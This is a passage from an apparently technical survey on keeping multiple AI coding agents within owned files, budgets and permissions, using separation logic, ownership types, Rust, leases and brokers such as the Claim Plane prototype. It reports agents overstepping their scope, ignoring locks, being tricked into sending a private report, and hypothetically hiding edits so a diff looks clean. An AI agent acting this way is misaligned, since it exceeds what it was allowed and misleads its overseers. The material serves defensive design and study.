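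An agent that creates a file chooses the name itself, and two agents may well choose the same one. Suppose agent P always puts its helper functions in a new file called `utils.py` in the repository's top directory. Add a portion of state in which agent S has already created a `utils.py` there. The outcome that agent P produces alone cannot be combined with this portion, because both contain the same path, so the right side of the locality condition is empty. But agent P still overwrites agent S's file, adds to it or picks another name, so the left side is not empty and the condition fails.

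If the agents share a directory, the later write may silently replace the earlier one. If they work in separate copies, git would report a conflict if the two files differ. Names inside files can also collide. The two agents might each define a web address `/quote` in different files, and git would merge them without reporting a conflict.

An alternative memory model in Raza and Gardner's paper suggests a remedy. It treats the set of free addresses as a separate resource, which a command must own to allocate or free a cell, but not to read or write an existing one. *Local Reasoning for the POSIX File System* (Gardner, Ntzik and Wright, 2014) applies a similar idea to POSIX, the standard for file systems on Unix-like computers. In its logic, a program that creates a directory must own the complete list of names in the parent directory, and the new name must be absent from that list. Removing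 a file requires owning only that file's entry.

By the same reasoning, an agent that creates files needs to own the namespace where it names them. The shop's orchestrator can let agent P create anything inside `pricing/` and agent S anything inside `shipping/`, and stop both from adding files to the top directory. Web addresses, database tables and branch names need owners too. If agents must create things in the same place, the orchestrator can give each its own prefix, or have a program generate random names that are almost certain to be unique.

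### Sandboxes and refusals

A program normally reaches only the memory that it allocated or received from another part of the program. An agent with a shell, however, works in a file system. *A Concurrent Specification of POSIX File Systems* (Ntzik, da Rocha Pinto and colleagues, 2018) describes a heap as a private namespace and a file system as a public one, in which any process can by default reach any part. File permissions don't solve this, because they apply to sets of processes and can't reserve a file for just one.

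A sandbox, an environment that limits what a process can reach, restores locality if it contains only the agent's footprint. Let σ1 be everything inside the sandbox and σ2 everything outside. The tools run on σ1 alone, so σ2 cannot affect their output or the agent's choices, and the agent cannot change σ2. The outcomes on the whole state are therefore f(σ1) * {σ2}. For example, a search of "the whole repository" reads only the footprint, and a command that sets everything to 0 changes only the footprint, so it does not harm others.

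The footprint has to include whatever the agent needs to read, such as libraries and test data, or private copies of them. The agent also depends on the path to its footprint. Ntzik and colleagues explain that looking up a path takes a separate read for each directory along it, and another process can rename a directory between reads. If agent S works in `shipping/` inside a live file system, nothing else may rename that directory while S runs.

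Some systems leave the other files in place but refuse access to them, for instance through a broker, a trusted program that handles every action. In the logic, a program that uses something it doesn't own faults, and no triple about it is true. An agent that is refused access instead receives an error message and continues, with the message as another input to its plan.

Suppose agent S tries to open `pricing/discounts.py`, and the broker returns "access denied" if the file exists and "not found" if it doesn't. Agent S writes its own discount function if it gets "not found", but if it gets "access denied", it infers that one exists and writes code that calls it. Agent P's decision to create the file therefore changes agent S's work, even though agent S never sees the contents. The specification in Gardner and colleagues' logic accounts for this by requiring a program that receives a "not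 found" error to own the place where the lookup failed, since the error reveals which names are absent there.

The remedy is to give the same answer for every path outside the footprint. A sandbox that doesn't contain the other files does this automatically, because any attempt to access them returns "not found". A broker has to replace the operating system's error messages, including those a shell command produces indirectly. Response times and shared limits can still reveal something about the other agents' work.

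### What the overseer may conclude

Suppose each of the shop's two agents works in a sandbox that contains only its own footprint, each owns the names it may create, and they exchange no messages. The overseer can then check each agent's work inside that agent's sandbox. If *rounded* is true in one sandbox and *quoted* is true in the other, *rounded \* quoted* is true of the combined files, and the overseer does not need to compare the two agents' actions.

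The code that the agents write must also be local when it runs. If Agent S's code loads every plugin in the top directory, it may pass its tests in the sandbox but behave differently in the merged shop. Code that opens only the files in *quoted* will behave as it did in the sandbox, as long as nobody changes those files.

*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, is more pessimistic about checking agents separately. It found no general framework for verifying multi-agent systems part by part, and argues that patterns such as cascading failures and collusion do not reduce to the properties of individual agents. Isolation of this kind prevents cascading failures during the run, because a failure can cascade only if one agent's output reaches another. Collusion is harder to rule out, because two copies of the same model might make matching choices without communicating. They still could not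 make a postcondition false after the overseer had correctly established it, but they could exploit whatever the specifications leave open.

The overseer can conclude less about agents without sandboxes. A complete list of changes can show that each agent wrote only to its own files. If the overseer confirms a postcondition from the final contents of those files alone, another agent's work elsewhere cannot make it false. For example, the overseer can confirm that every price in a table in `pricing/` is a multiple of 5 cents even if the agent had no sandbox. But a test that passed in the full repository may have used files that the agent didn't own, and a trial of the agent in isolation doesn't show how it will behave when it can see other agents' work.

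If a record of reads shows that no tool output in a particular run depended on anything outside the footprint, the agent could have produced the same result in a sandbox, and the overseer may treat that run as local. The agent's own account of what it read would not be enough. The record has to include files that tests and other programs opened on the agent's behalf, as well as directory listings and failed lookups.

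## Ownership types, borrowing and permissions that can be used only once

In separation logic, ownership appears only in the proof, which somebody has to write. Type checking takes less work because a compiler does it automatically. A *type* classifies a value, for example as an integer or a list of orders, and a type checker rejects any program that uses a value in a way its type doesn't allow. Some types also record who owns a value, or how many times a program may use it. Checking these types can show that two parts of a program touch different data but, unlike a proof, can't show that either part computes the right answer.

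### One owner for every object

Clarke, Potter and Noble introduced ownership types in 1998 for object-oriented programs, which keep their data in objects that hold references to one another. Every object has exactly one owner, usually another object, and keeps that owner for as long as it exists. *Ownership Types*, a survey of the field by Clarke, Östlund and colleagues, describes the result as a set of nested boxes. Each object has a box that contains the objects it owns and their boxes.

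The 1998 system enforces *owners-as-dominators*, the property that every chain of references from outside an object's box to something inside it passes through that object. To guarantee this, the type checker lets an object refer only to the things it owns directly and to anything that lies directly in one of the boxes around it, such as a sibling with the same owner. The object therefore may not refer to anything inside a sibling's box.

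The standard example is a list that owns the chain of links storing its entries. Code outside the list can add or retrieve entries through the list but cannot hold a reference to a link, so it cannot put a sorted list out of order. The type of each link names the list as its owner with the word `this`, which has that meaning only inside the list, so outside code cannot write the type needed to store a link. Under the same rule, the type checker rejects some useful programs, such as those that use an iterator, a separate object that steps through a list by holding a reference to the current link.

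Applying this rule to agents is an inference, but the parallel is close. In the online shop, suppose the orchestrator owns agent P, agent S and the config file. Agent P owns `pricing/` and agent S owns `shipping/`. Owners-as-dominators would then have these consequences:

- Agent P may not open a file in `shipping/`. It may only send a request to agent S.
- Agent S may not give agent P a direct reference to one of its half-finished files.
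- The orchestrator may not open files in `shipping/` either, because it owns agent S and not the files themselves. It has to ask agent S for them.
- A third agent that reviews the code in both directories is in the same position as the iterator, and the rule forbids it.
- Agents P and S may both use the config file, because it is their sibling.

The last consequence is a problem because agent P could still convert the free-shipping threshold to cents while agent S relies on it in euros. Owners-as-dominators controls the route to a resource but does not limit how many siblings may use that route. To make the config file exclusive, the orchestrator would have to put it in one agent's box.

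Later systems relax the rule. Some let an object lend a reference to its internals for a single call. Others, called *owners-as-modifiers* systems, let outsiders hold read-only references but allow only the owner to make changes. This second approach would permit the reviewing agent.

### Resources with two owners

When every object has a single owner, any two owners' boxes of objects are either nested or completely separate. If neither of two subagents is inside the other, they own nothing in common, so their resource lists don't need to be compared. *Multiple Ownership* (Cameron, Drossopoulou and colleagues, 2007) shows how a type checker can use this fact and when it stops being true.

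In one example, workers in a company own projects, and projects own tasks. Delaying a project lengthens all its tasks. Project 2 contains task 3, while project 3 contains tasks 4 and 5. A delay reads and writes only the project's own box, so the checker can conclude that delays to projects 2 and 3 do not interfere. Without ownership, it would have to assume that delaying any project might change any task.

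Then the company reorganises, and every task belongs to both a project and a worker. Task 2, for instance, belongs to project 1 and worker 2. A tree of single owners cannot represent this. If projects own the tasks, a worker who goes on leave has no permission to delay them. Programmers usually get around this by moving everything into the company's box. The type checker accepts the program, but ownership no longer helps, because a change to one task again counts as a possible change to all of them.

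Cameron and colleagues instead let boxes overlap, so that task 2 is in the boxes of both project 1 and worker 2. The programmer declares which boxes intersect and which are disjoint. The checker then reports that delaying project 1 and delaying worker 2 may interfere, but it can still treat disjoint boxes separately. The need for overlapping boxes seems common, as Cameron and colleagues cite a study of running programs in which up to 75% of ownership structures required more than one owner.

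Software tasks for agents overlap in the same way. The shop's code is divided into `pricing/` and `shipping/`, but an agent that adds gift vouchers may need to change both. Giving every agent the whole repository would be like moving everything into the company's box. With overlapping boxes, the overseer could at least see which agents' work needs a joint check. The parallel rule still would not apply to those agents, because the separating conjunction requires disjoint portions.

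### Moving and borrowing in Rust

Rust is a programming language for software that needs close control over memory, such as operating systems and browsers. It brought ownership checks into mainstream programming. *RustBelt* (Jung, Jourdan and colleagues, 2018) describes ownership in Rust as a right to act on a resource. Only one holder has this right at a time, and the holder can *move* it to someone else. In one of the paper's examples, a thread (a part of a program that runs alongside others) creates a list and sends it to another thread. If the sender's code then adds an element to the list, the compiler rejects the program.

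Moving a resource into a function is awkward when the function needs it only briefly. *A Calculus for Borrowability* (Chen, Long and Xie, 2026) illustrates this with a log file. If writing to the file takes ownership of it, the write function has to return the file before the program can write again. A function that joins the contents of two files could not receive the same file twice, although reading a file twice does no harm.

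Rust solves both problems with *borrowing*, which gives temporary access without changing the owner. For a file `f`, `&f` is a read-only borrow and `&mut f` also allows changes. At any time, a file can have either any number of read-only borrows or one borrow that allows changes. The compiler accepts `cat(&f, &f)`, which reads the file twice, but rejects `copy(&f, &mut f)`, which would read the file while overwriting it. When a borrow ends, the owner regains full access, and only the owner can close the file.

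In the shop, the orchestrator could own the config file and lend it to both agents for reading. Agent P could not convert the amounts to cents until agent S's borrow had ended. (Fractional permissions express similar sharing in separation logic.)

It is hard to decide when agent S's borrow ends. Rust's compiler finds the last use of a borrow in the program's text. Agent S has no such text and may decide to read the config file again at any moment, so the orchestrator would have to wait until agent S finished or explicitly gave up the file. The compiler can also stop a program from using a variable after a move, but agent S might still have the old threshold in its transcript after giving up the file.

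### What RustBelt proved

Rust's borrowing rule is too strict for some necessary code. A lock, for example, lets several threads take turns changing the same data. Rust's standard library implements locks with code marked `unsafe`, which can use raw pointers. The compiler does not check whether two raw pointers lead to the same memory. The library's developers say that other programmers can use these components safely as long as they write no unsafe code. But Jung and colleagues point to past bugs in which several libraries that each seemed safe alone were unsafe when used together.

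RustBelt formally proves these safety claims for a smaller language with Rust's central features. Jung and colleagues defined this language and gave each of its types a meaning in Iris, a form of concurrent separation logic. They then proved that the typing rules are sound under this meaning, and that a program which satisfies it never has undefined behaviour, such as two threads accessing the same memory without coordination while at least one changes it. They verified every step with Coq, a program that checks mathematical proofs.

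This proof covers code that the typing rules accept. Unsafe code does things the rules would reject, so it needs its own proof. RustBelt derives from each library's interface a condition that the unsafe code inside must meet, and proves this condition for versions of several standard components, including two kinds of lock. Once a library has this proof, any well-typed program can use the library without a new one.

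The result does not cover all of Rust, because the smaller language omits some features and uses a simplified model of memory. The compiler can also have bugs. Chen and colleagues surveyed the soundness problems users had reported against it and found 24 of the kind their own type system is meant to prevent.

For agents, tools are the natural counterpart of unsafe libraries. A tool that merges branches or changes a database's structure can affect state that other agents rely on, even if its description doesn't mention this. Somebody has to show that each tool accesses only what is declared in its interface. This has to be done once per tool rather than once per run, which saves considerable work if many agents use the same few tools.

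### Token budgets that nobody can copy

A value is *affine* if a program may use it at most once. This suits a token budget, since two subagents must not spend the same tokens. *Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) applies the idea to the money that agents spend on calls to language models.

Khan first collected 63 confirmed cases from 2023 to 2026 in which agents had spent more than their users intended. They came from public bug reports about 21 agent projects. One user lost about $2,150, and another spent $235 in four days because of a loop in Claude Code. Khan searched for reports of overspending, so the collection shows that the problem recurs but not how often.

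Khan then wrote a Rust library in which a budget is an affine value with three main operations:

- *Spend* uses up the budget and returns what remains, along with a receipt.
- *Split* uses up the budget and returns two smaller ones that add up to it.
- *Merge* uses up two budgets and returns their total.

An orchestrator can split its budget, move one piece to each subagent and merge the leftovers. The compiler rejects code that copies a budget, spends it twice or uses it after splitting it. A program can still drop a budget without spending it, but it then loses the right to spend that amount and cannot exceed the limit by doing so.

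Khan tested the approach on a mistake that recurs in the bug reports. Three subagents share a counter. Each checks that enough money remains, makes its call and then records the cost. All three can pass the check before any has recorded its cost. In the experiment, a call cost 23 units (a unit was a thousandth of a cent), but the program had to reserve an estimated 31 units beforehand. Each version ran 30 times.

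| Version | Budget | Calls made | Spent |
| :- | -: | -: | -: |
| Shared counter without a lock, in Python | 60 | 3 | 69 |
| Shared counter with a lock, in Python | 60 | 1 | 23 |
| Affine budget split three ways, in Rust | 60 | 0 | 0 |
| Affine budget split three ways, in Rust | 100 | 3 | 69 |

The counter without a lock went over budget in all 30 trials, and the other versions never did, so a correct lock was as effective as affine types. The advantage of the types is that the compiler rejects the faulty version, as it did with all three of Khan's Rust translations of the mistake.

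The table also shows a drawback of exclusive ownership. Splitting 60 units three ways gives each subagent 20, which is too little for a call, even though the whole budget would have covered one. Khan's library also offers a shared pool behind a lock, from which each subagent reserves the cost of its next call. In one trial with Rig, a Rust framework for building agents, four subagents shared a pool of $0.05 and spent $0.04.

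Types protect only the bookkeeping. The program enforces the limit at run time by subtracting an estimated cost before each call and refusing the call if too little remains. The default estimator reserves four to six times the actual cost, but the estimate can still be too low when a provider charges for hidden reasoning that the output limit does not cover. The library also relies on the provider to report what each call used. In a simulation where the provider reported half the true usage, 666 of 1,000 sessions exceeded the budget.

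Khan lists other limits. A budget exists inside one running program, so agents on different machines cannot share it without additional software. Unsafe code elsewhere in the program could forge a budget. Most of the catalogued cases involved Python, which has no affine types.

### Permissions that run out

Agenra, a language for writing agents' permissions, also treats authority as something an agent can use up, but checks it at run time. In *Agenra*, Shivakumar, Priya and Gao (2026) wrote the decision-making code in Lean, which also lets programmers prove facts about their programs. Before a tool runs, Agenra looks for the first permission on a list that matches the call and has uses left, and deducts one use from it. The agent does not get the use back if the tool fails.

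This can have a surprising effect when somebody extends a permission. Suppose an agent may delete file B once and file A once, and its permissions appear in that order. The application's developer then widens the B permission to cover either file:

| Calls | B once, then A once | A or B once, then A once |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Delete A, then B | Both succeed | Agenra refuses to delete B |
| Delete B, then A | Both succeed | Both succeed |
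| Delete A twice | Agenra refuses the repeat | Both succeed |

After the change, deleting A uses up the widened permission because that permission comes first on the list. The remaining permission covers only A, so the agent can no longer delete B, but it can delete A again, which the original list did not allow. Adding a resource to a permission has therefore blocked a legitimate workflow and allowed a forbidden one. A test that deletes B and then A would miss both problems, as would a check that each file can be deleted on its own.

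A cleverer way to choose permissions would fix this example but not every case. Suppose one permission allows the agent to delete file A or B, another allows it to delete A or C, and each works once. The agent deletes A. If Agenra uses up the first permission, the agent can no longer delete B, and if it uses up the second, the agent can no longer delete C. No fixed method can always choose correctly without knowing which file the agent will want to delete next. Barth and Mitchell proved a general version of this in 2006 for licences to play digital media.

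Shivakumar and colleagues proved that adding a separate permission at the end of the list never blocks a sequence of calls that used to succeed. This resembles safety monotonicity, the part of the locality condition that lets a command still run when more state is present. Widening a permission has no such guarantee because it changes one that the agent already had. Added permissions can still be dangerous. For example, a second permission to delete A preserves every old workflow but also lets the agent delete A twice.

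To catch harmful changes, Agenra compares the old and new lists and tries to prove that every sequence of calls that succeeded before still succeeds. Shivakumar and colleagues tested this on 51 changes they wrote themselves. Agenra certified all 21 that preserved the old workflows and none of the 30 that broke one. It also certified a real change to Dyad, an AI app builder, which raised a limit on free messages from five to ten.

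The proofs assume that calls happen one at a time, so they do not cover subagents that use the same permissions at the same time. They also assume that the tools are described correctly. When Shivakumar and colleagues registered a tool with fewer effects than it had, Agenra let it delete something that the permissions did not allow it to delete.

### Programs that agents write

A type checker examines code before it runs, but an agent chooses its actions as it goes. When the shop's orchestrator starts agent S, there is no program yet that lists the files S will open. Khan's types apply to the code around the model, such as the code that splits a budget among subagents. Another option is to make the agent write a typed program for each action.

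*Language-Based Agent Control* (Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova, 2026) takes this approach with Haskell, whose types show whether a program reads files, uses the network or has other effects. Its system, ELBA, prompts the model for a program of a particular type and runs the program only if it passes the type check. Otherwise, ELBA returns the error to the model, which tries again.

One of their agents compiles a bibliography in which every entry must come from DBLP, a database of computer science papers. The tools give each entry they fetch from DBLP the type `Trusted Bib`, and no other code can create a value of that type. The function that adds entries to the bibliography accepts only values of this type. The agent can sort and filter the entries freely, but the type check rejects a program that would add an invented one to the bibliography.

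ELBA controls file access in a similar way. To open a file, a program needs a `Path`, a value that carries the right to use one directory and everything below it. The file's name as text is not enough. Given a `Path` for `shipping/`, agent S could derive one for `shipping/rates.py`. Types alone cannot keep every access inside the directory, because a name inside `shipping/` might be a link to a file elsewhere, so ELBA follows such links at run time and refuses any that lead outside.

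The rules also cover subagents. An agent's program can search DBLP and call a new agent with the first result in its prompt. The new agent then writes the next program. ELBA can check each step before it runs, even though nobody could have checked the whole sequence in advance. The new agent's program must have the type that its parent's program requires, so a parent can give a subagent only the same restrictions or stricter ones.

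A program can't forge a `Path`, but nothing described so far makes one exclusive. An orchestrator could give the same `Path` to two subagents, and both programs would pass the type check. Exclusive ownership would require an affine `Path`, which a program could give to only one subagent. Combining ELBA's typed tools with Khan's affine values looks feasible, since Rust and some extensions of Haskell limit how often a program may use a value. The combination would still cover only actions that go through the typed tools, because an agent with an ordinary shell can open any file that the operating system allows.

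Types also do not stop the model from choosing badly among permitted actions. The bibliography agent can add a genuine DBLP entry unrelated to the user's request. A subagent can use its whole budget on useless searches. Agent S can stay inside `shipping/` and still write code that charges for delivery on orders that should ship free.

Permissions checked at run time have the same limit. Shivakumar and colleagues gave agents the task of sending a summary of a private report, and tried to trick them into sending the full report. With no protection, an agent based on the Qwen model sent the full report in 15 of 20 attacked runs. Agenra reduced this to zero, as did a simpler guard they wrote by hand. But the agent completed its task in only 5 of the 20 runs, with or without protection.

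## Declaring and enforcing ownership while agents work

Typed tools can keep an agent within its own resources, but most coding agents also have an ordinary shell, so an orchestrator needs other ways to assign resources and enforce the assignment. The weakest is a written instruction, followed in roughly increasing order of strength by separate working copies, locks, a check of the finished change, and a broker that refuses writes to anything the agent doesn't own.

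### Written instructions

In Claude Code's agent teams, ownership is only an instruction. According to Anthropic, agent teams don't give each teammate its own worktree, so all teammates edit the same checkout. A lead can have teammates write plans first, but Anthropic says Claude Code approves each plan as soon as it arrives, without the lead reviewing it. Agents P and S could therefore both start editing before anyone has compared their plans.

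Clear instructions do help agents stay within scope. In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave each of three coding agents 128 tasks, such as cancelling jobs and deleting old files. The requests left out important limits, such as deleting only the user's own files. The agents proposed 143 actions outside the intended scope, and 132 of these broke a rule that appeared in neither the request nor the tools' output. When the researchers added a short statement of the missing limits to each request and reran every task, no agent proposed an out-of-scope action in any of the 384 runs.

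These statements came from the benchmark's answer key, so they gave the correct limits exactly. An orchestrator has to set limits before anyone knows the correct ones. It also can't rely on a second model to catch mistakes. The three products' automatic permission checkers approved 54% to 93% of the out-of-scope actions under the original requests. When Yang and colleagues resubmitted recorded actions with the limits stated, the checkers still approved 8% to 26%.

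Geng and Neubig (2026), in *Effective Strategies for Asynchronous Software Engineering Agents*, compared giving agents instructions alone with giving them separate working copies. In the instruction-only version, all agents shared one directory, and a manager gave them different files and warned them not to interfere with each other. The scores below are percentages for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

| Task | One agent | Several agents, instructions only | Several agents, separate copies |
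| :- | -: | -: | -: |
| Writing Python libraries | 53.1 | 56.1 | 59.1 |
| Reproducing research papers | 57.2 | 55.5 | 63.3 |

Instructions worked better for the libraries, where the files and their dependencies were clear from the start. For the papers, the manager had to work out the structure itself, and several agents with instructions did slightly worse than one agent alone.

After a run of this kind, the overseer knows what the orchestrator told each agent, but not whether the agents complied. An agent can overstep while trying to do the job well. In an example from *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), an agent had to complete one function in one named file, but it also created a test file for the function. Many projects may not state any boundaries. *A Gated Spec-Driven Workflow* (2026) cites Madatha's study of 10,008 repositories, which found that fewer than 1% of agent configuration files declare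 permission boundaries.

### Separate working copies

A git worktree is a separate directory with its own files and branch, which shares the repository's history with the main checkout. Anthropic's *Run parallel sessions with worktrees* describes how Claude Code keeps an agent inside one. It blocks four kinds of action:

- editing a file in the main checkout;
- running a command from the main checkout, or from a directory that Claude Code can't confirm is outside it;
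- redirecting git to the main checkout;
- running a command whose text doesn't let Claude Code verify that any git operations stay in the worktree.

If these checks pass, the overseer can conclude that neither agent overwrote the other's files during the run, and that each branch contains one agent's work. Agent S also can't find agent P's half-finished functions, because S's copy of `pricing/` stays as it was when S started.

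But a worktree doesn't give an agent exclusive ownership of anything in the repository. Each agent has a complete copy, so both may change the same file, and agent S may write code that depends on a function agent P is replacing. The conflict appears when somebody merges the branches, or later, as the stale price did in the cache example.

Resolving a merge conflict can also make it unclear which agent is responsible for which code. In Geng and Neubig's system, the agent whose commit causes the conflict has to fix it. That agent may then rewrite lines that belong to another agent, in which case an earlier local check of those lines no longer applies.

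Worktrees also separate only files. According to Anthropic, they share the repository's `.git` directory, some plugins and saved permission approvals. If a user chooses "don't ask again" for a command in one worktree, the approval usually applies in the others. Users can have Claude Code copy untracked settings files, such as `.env`, into every new worktree. If the shop's `.env` file holds the address of the test database, agents P and S would edit separate copies of the code but change the same database rows.

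### Locks, leases and fencing tokens

When agents share a directory, a lock can reserve a file for one of them. In *AgentRoom* (2026), an agent calls a tool to claim a file, and the claim fails if another agent already holds the file. If every agent claims each file before using it and keeps the claim until finished, no two agents use the same file at the same time.

Agents don't always follow such a protocol. Lin's *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* describes an experiment at Cursor, a coding tool company, in which agents with equal roles used a lock-protected shared file to divide up the work. Some agents held the lock too long or never released it, and some changed the file without taking the lock. Twenty agents achieved about as much as two or three because they spent most of their time waiting. Lin's later *Towards self-driving codebases* adds that more prompting didn't help.

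A time limit solves the problem of an agent that never releases a lock. A lock with a time limit is called a *lease*. But a lease creates another problem, which Kleppmann (2016) explains with a program that stops for a while:

1. Client 1 takes the lease on a file and then pauses.
2. The lease expires, and client 2 takes it and writes to the file.
3. Client 1 resumes, unaware that its lease has expired, and writes over client 2's work.

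Client 1 can't prevent this by checking the lease just before writing, because it might pause between the check and the write. Kleppmann's solution is a *fencing token*, a number that increases each time a client takes the lease. Client 1 has token 33 and client 2 has token 34, and each sends its token with every write. Once the storage server has accepted a write with token 34, it rejects any write with token 33.

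This probably matters more for agents than for ordinary programs, because an agent may wait a long time for a model's response, a test run or a person's approval. Suppose agent S leases the config file for ten minutes and then runs tests for fifteen. Agent P could take the lease when it expires and change the file before S writes its own version. An ordinary file system would accept both writes because it doesn't check fencing tokens, so the agents have to write through a program that does.

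Lin's team replaced the locks with a simpler method, which let agents read freely but rejected a write if the state had changed since the agent last read it. *Multi-agent Collaboration with State Management* (2026) applies this idea to files by giving each one a version number. When a write is rejected, the agent receives the file's current contents, the changes, and a short reservation so that it can try again. This prevents agents from overwriting changes they haven't seen, but it doesn't keep them to separate files, so the overseer can't assume that their portions are disjoint, as the parallel rule requires them to be.

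### Checking the finished change

A program can compare the files an agent changed with the files it owned. *A Gated Spec-Driven Workflow* requires that any change outside the declared files stop the current round of work. If agent S's branch differs from its starting point only in `shipping/` and the config file, the overseer may conclude that merging it will change no other tracked file.

The comparison shows only the difference between two states. Agent S could edit a function in `pricing/`, run its tests successfully and then restore the original. The list of changes would look correct, but the tests would have run on code that won't be merged. The overseer should therefore run the tests again on the final version. A git comparison also leaves out files that git ignores, database rows and anything the agent only read.

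*A Gated Spec-Driven Workflow* acknowledges that an agent following instructions carries out almost all of its controls, so most of them are no stronger than the instructions. A check is more reliable when the program that merges the work runs it, rather than an agent. *Aegis OS* (2026) does something similar when an agent submits changes from its private workspace. It examines every changed file before changing the shared copy, and rejects the whole submission if any part conflicts with another agent's work. It can also run a command that tests the combined code. If one agent renames a function and another still calls the old name, the test fails before the shared files change.

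A check at the end runs only after the agent has used its time and tokens. If agent S edited a file in `pricing/`, which it doesn't own, in its first minute, all the work it built on that edit may have to be discarded.

### Brokers

A broker can refuse an edit before it happens. In *ATM* (Huang, 2026), agents propose writes to shared files but don't carry them out. The broker divides files into smaller units and decides whether two proposed writes overlap. It may let both proceed, combine them, make one wait, or refuse a write. When it can't establish that two writes are compatible, it doesn't let them run in parallel. A separate component then applies the approved writes. The design covers agents that share one controlled workspace, but not those that work in separate clones and submit pull requests.

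*L3M* (Eisenach, George and colleagues, 2026) gives each agent tokens for the directories, branches and network hosts it may use. Every file tool requires such a token, so an agent that reads a malicious instruction may attempt a forbidden write but can't complete it through these tools. The researchers proved that a new agent's permissions never exceed those of the agent that created it. As with ELBA's paths, this limit alone doesn't make the permissions exclusive.

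A broker supports a stronger conclusion than the earlier methods, namely that no write that passed through it went outside the agent's permissions. That conclusion doesn't cover writes that bypass the broker. Eisenach and colleagues state that their argument doesn't cover an unsandboxed shell and that they have no safety theorem for a whole session.

### Claim Plane, step by step

*Claim Plane* (Nikolaev, July 2026) combines several of these methods in a prototype for coding agents. The prototype lets an agent gain ownership of more files while it works.

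Before an agent starts, a person, a model or another program must declare what the agent plans to do. Nikolaev calls this declaration a *ChangeIntent*. It lists the exact version of the repository the agent starts from, the resources the agent will use and how it will use them, the work it depends on, and the tests its result must pass. Permission to write to a file doesn't include permission to delete or rename it.

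The declaration divides the planned operations into *committed* and *contingent* ones. A committed write reserves the resource immediately, while a contingent write, which the agent may turn out to need, reserves nothing yet.

**Atomic admission.** Claim Plane uses a single database transaction to compare the new declaration with those of all active agents, so two agents can't both claim a file at the same moment. If two agents' committed writes are separate, both may start. They may edit the same file if they declared different regions, but a later check must confirm that each stayed within its region. If their writes conflict, one agent has to wait or somebody has to divide the work differently. Claim Plane doesn't treat an unclear overlap as safe.

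When an agent first attempts a contingent write, Claim Plane tries to promote it by creating a new version of the declaration that lists it as committed. If the agent declared a broad pattern such as `pricing/*`, the new version commits only the file the agent is trying to write. Claim Plane then repeats the admission check against the currently active agents. If the check succeeds, the write goes ahead. Otherwise, the old declaration stays in force and the broker refuses the write.

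**Leases and fencing tokens.** Only one writer at a time may hold the lease on a working copy. An operating-system lock also stops a second instance of Claim Plane on the same machine from managing that working copy. Each new lease has a higher fencing token than the last, and the broker checks the lease before every operation, so an agent that resumes after losing its lease can't write.

**Integration from frozen snapshots.** Claim Plane freezes a copy of each agent's files, saves the changes as a patch and runs the tests on that copy. It then merges the same patch, byte for byte, after any work it depends on. Without the frozen copy, an agent could change a file after the tests passed but before the merge.

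Promotion resembles the way Infer builds up a precondition. Infer can add whatever is missing, but Claim Plane has to check that nobody else owns it.

### Agent S needs a file in `pricing/`

Suppose agent P declares a committed write to all of `pricing/`, and agent S declares a committed write to `shipping/` and a contingent one to `pricing/*`. Claim Plane admits both agents' declarations because agent S's contingent write doesn't reserve anything.

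Halfway through, agent S discovers that `pricing/summary.py`, which prints the order summary, contains its own copy of the old delivery rates. Unless somebody updates it, customers will see one delivery charge in the summary and another at checkout. Agent S tries to edit the file, and Claim Plane narrows the request from `pricing/*` to `pricing/summary.py`. But agent P has reserved the whole directory, so the promotion fails. Agent S keeps its original permissions, and the broker refuses the edit.

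The orchestrator can now let agent P finish and then have agent S edit the merged version, or it can ask agent P to make the change. If agent P needs only `pricing/rounding.py`, the orchestrator can also narrow agent P's declaration. Agent S's next attempt would then succeed, and the two agents would again own separate files.

The result depends heavily on the original declarations:

| Agent P's committed write | Agent S's declaration for `pricing/` | Result |
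| :- | :- | :- |
| All of `pricing/` | Committed: all of `pricing/` | The agents have to work one after the other |
| All of `pricing/` | Contingent: `pricing/*` | Both start, but the broker refuses S's edit |
| Only `rounding.py` | Contingent: `pricing/*` | Both start, and S's edit succeeds |
| Only `rounding.py` | None | Both start, but the broker refuses S's edit even though nobody else needs the file |
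| Only `rounding.py` | Committed: `summary.py` | Both start, and S's edit succeeds |

A broad declaration prevents parallel work, while a narrow one blocks legitimate edits. Contingent writes soften this trade-off, but somebody still has to foresee that agent S might need `pricing/`, and agent P can still reserve more than it uses. The two agents can also block each other if agent P needs a file in `shipping/` while agent S needs one in `pricing/`. Both promotions then fail until one agent gives something up.

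### The safety proposition

Nikolaev states an informal safety proposition, with a sketch of a proof. It says that Claim Plane accepts no change outside the committed operations in the agent's current, admitted declaration. The proposition rests on four assumptions:

1. Every change to the repository that Claim Plane is supposed to control passes through the broker.
2. The transaction that admits or promotes a declaration is atomic, so it either takes effect completely or not at all.
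3. The system enforces the operating-system lock and the fencing token.
4. The final check examines the version of the files that the broker recorded.

The first assumption is the hardest to meet for an agent with a shell, since almost any command can write a file. The strict version of the prototype uses Linux's sandboxing features to prevent this, but isolation is weaker on macOS. The broker also records the state of the repository after each operation, so it can detect a change it didn't make and refuse further work. This check doesn't cover files that git ignores. The lock and the lease database work on a single machine, and Nikolaev notes that a system with several machines would need a shared authority for leases.

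Even if all four assumptions hold, the proposition covers only the part of the locality condition that limits what an agent can change. If two agents' committed writes were judged separate at admission, the overseer can conclude that neither agent changed what the other owned, but either may still have been influenced by what the other owned.

### The six-pair test

Nikolaev tried the prototype on six pairs of tasks from CooperBench, three labeled conflicting and three labeled clean. In the static version, every write in the plan was committed from the start. The dynamic version used the same plans but kept contingent writes separate.

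| Method | Pairs that passed | Pairs run one after the other |
| :- | -: | -: |
| Parallel, with no coordination | 2 of 6 | 0 of 6 |
| Claim Plane, static | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
| Claim Plane, dynamic | 3 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
| Always serial | 4 of 6 | 6 of 6 |

Static ownership scored best but allowed no parallel work, because the plans listed so many files that every pair overlapped. The dynamic version let half the pairs start in parallel and promoted seven writes. It also stopped two agents that tried to make undeclared changes.

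The sample is too small to rank the methods, as Nikolaev emphasises. Each method ran only once on each pair. The static version passed three pairs that the dynamic version failed, and the reverse never happened. If the two were equally good, three differences would all favour the same method one time in four. The static and always-serial versions both ran every pair in sequence, yet their scores differ by two. Chance may explain that gap, although the static version's broker and declared plans could also have contributed.

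The test was easier than real work in one respect, because the agents' starting information used the locations of the changes in the benchmark's reference solutions. It also didn't measure speed, since model calls ran one at a time even in the parallel version.

### Why footprints are hard to predict

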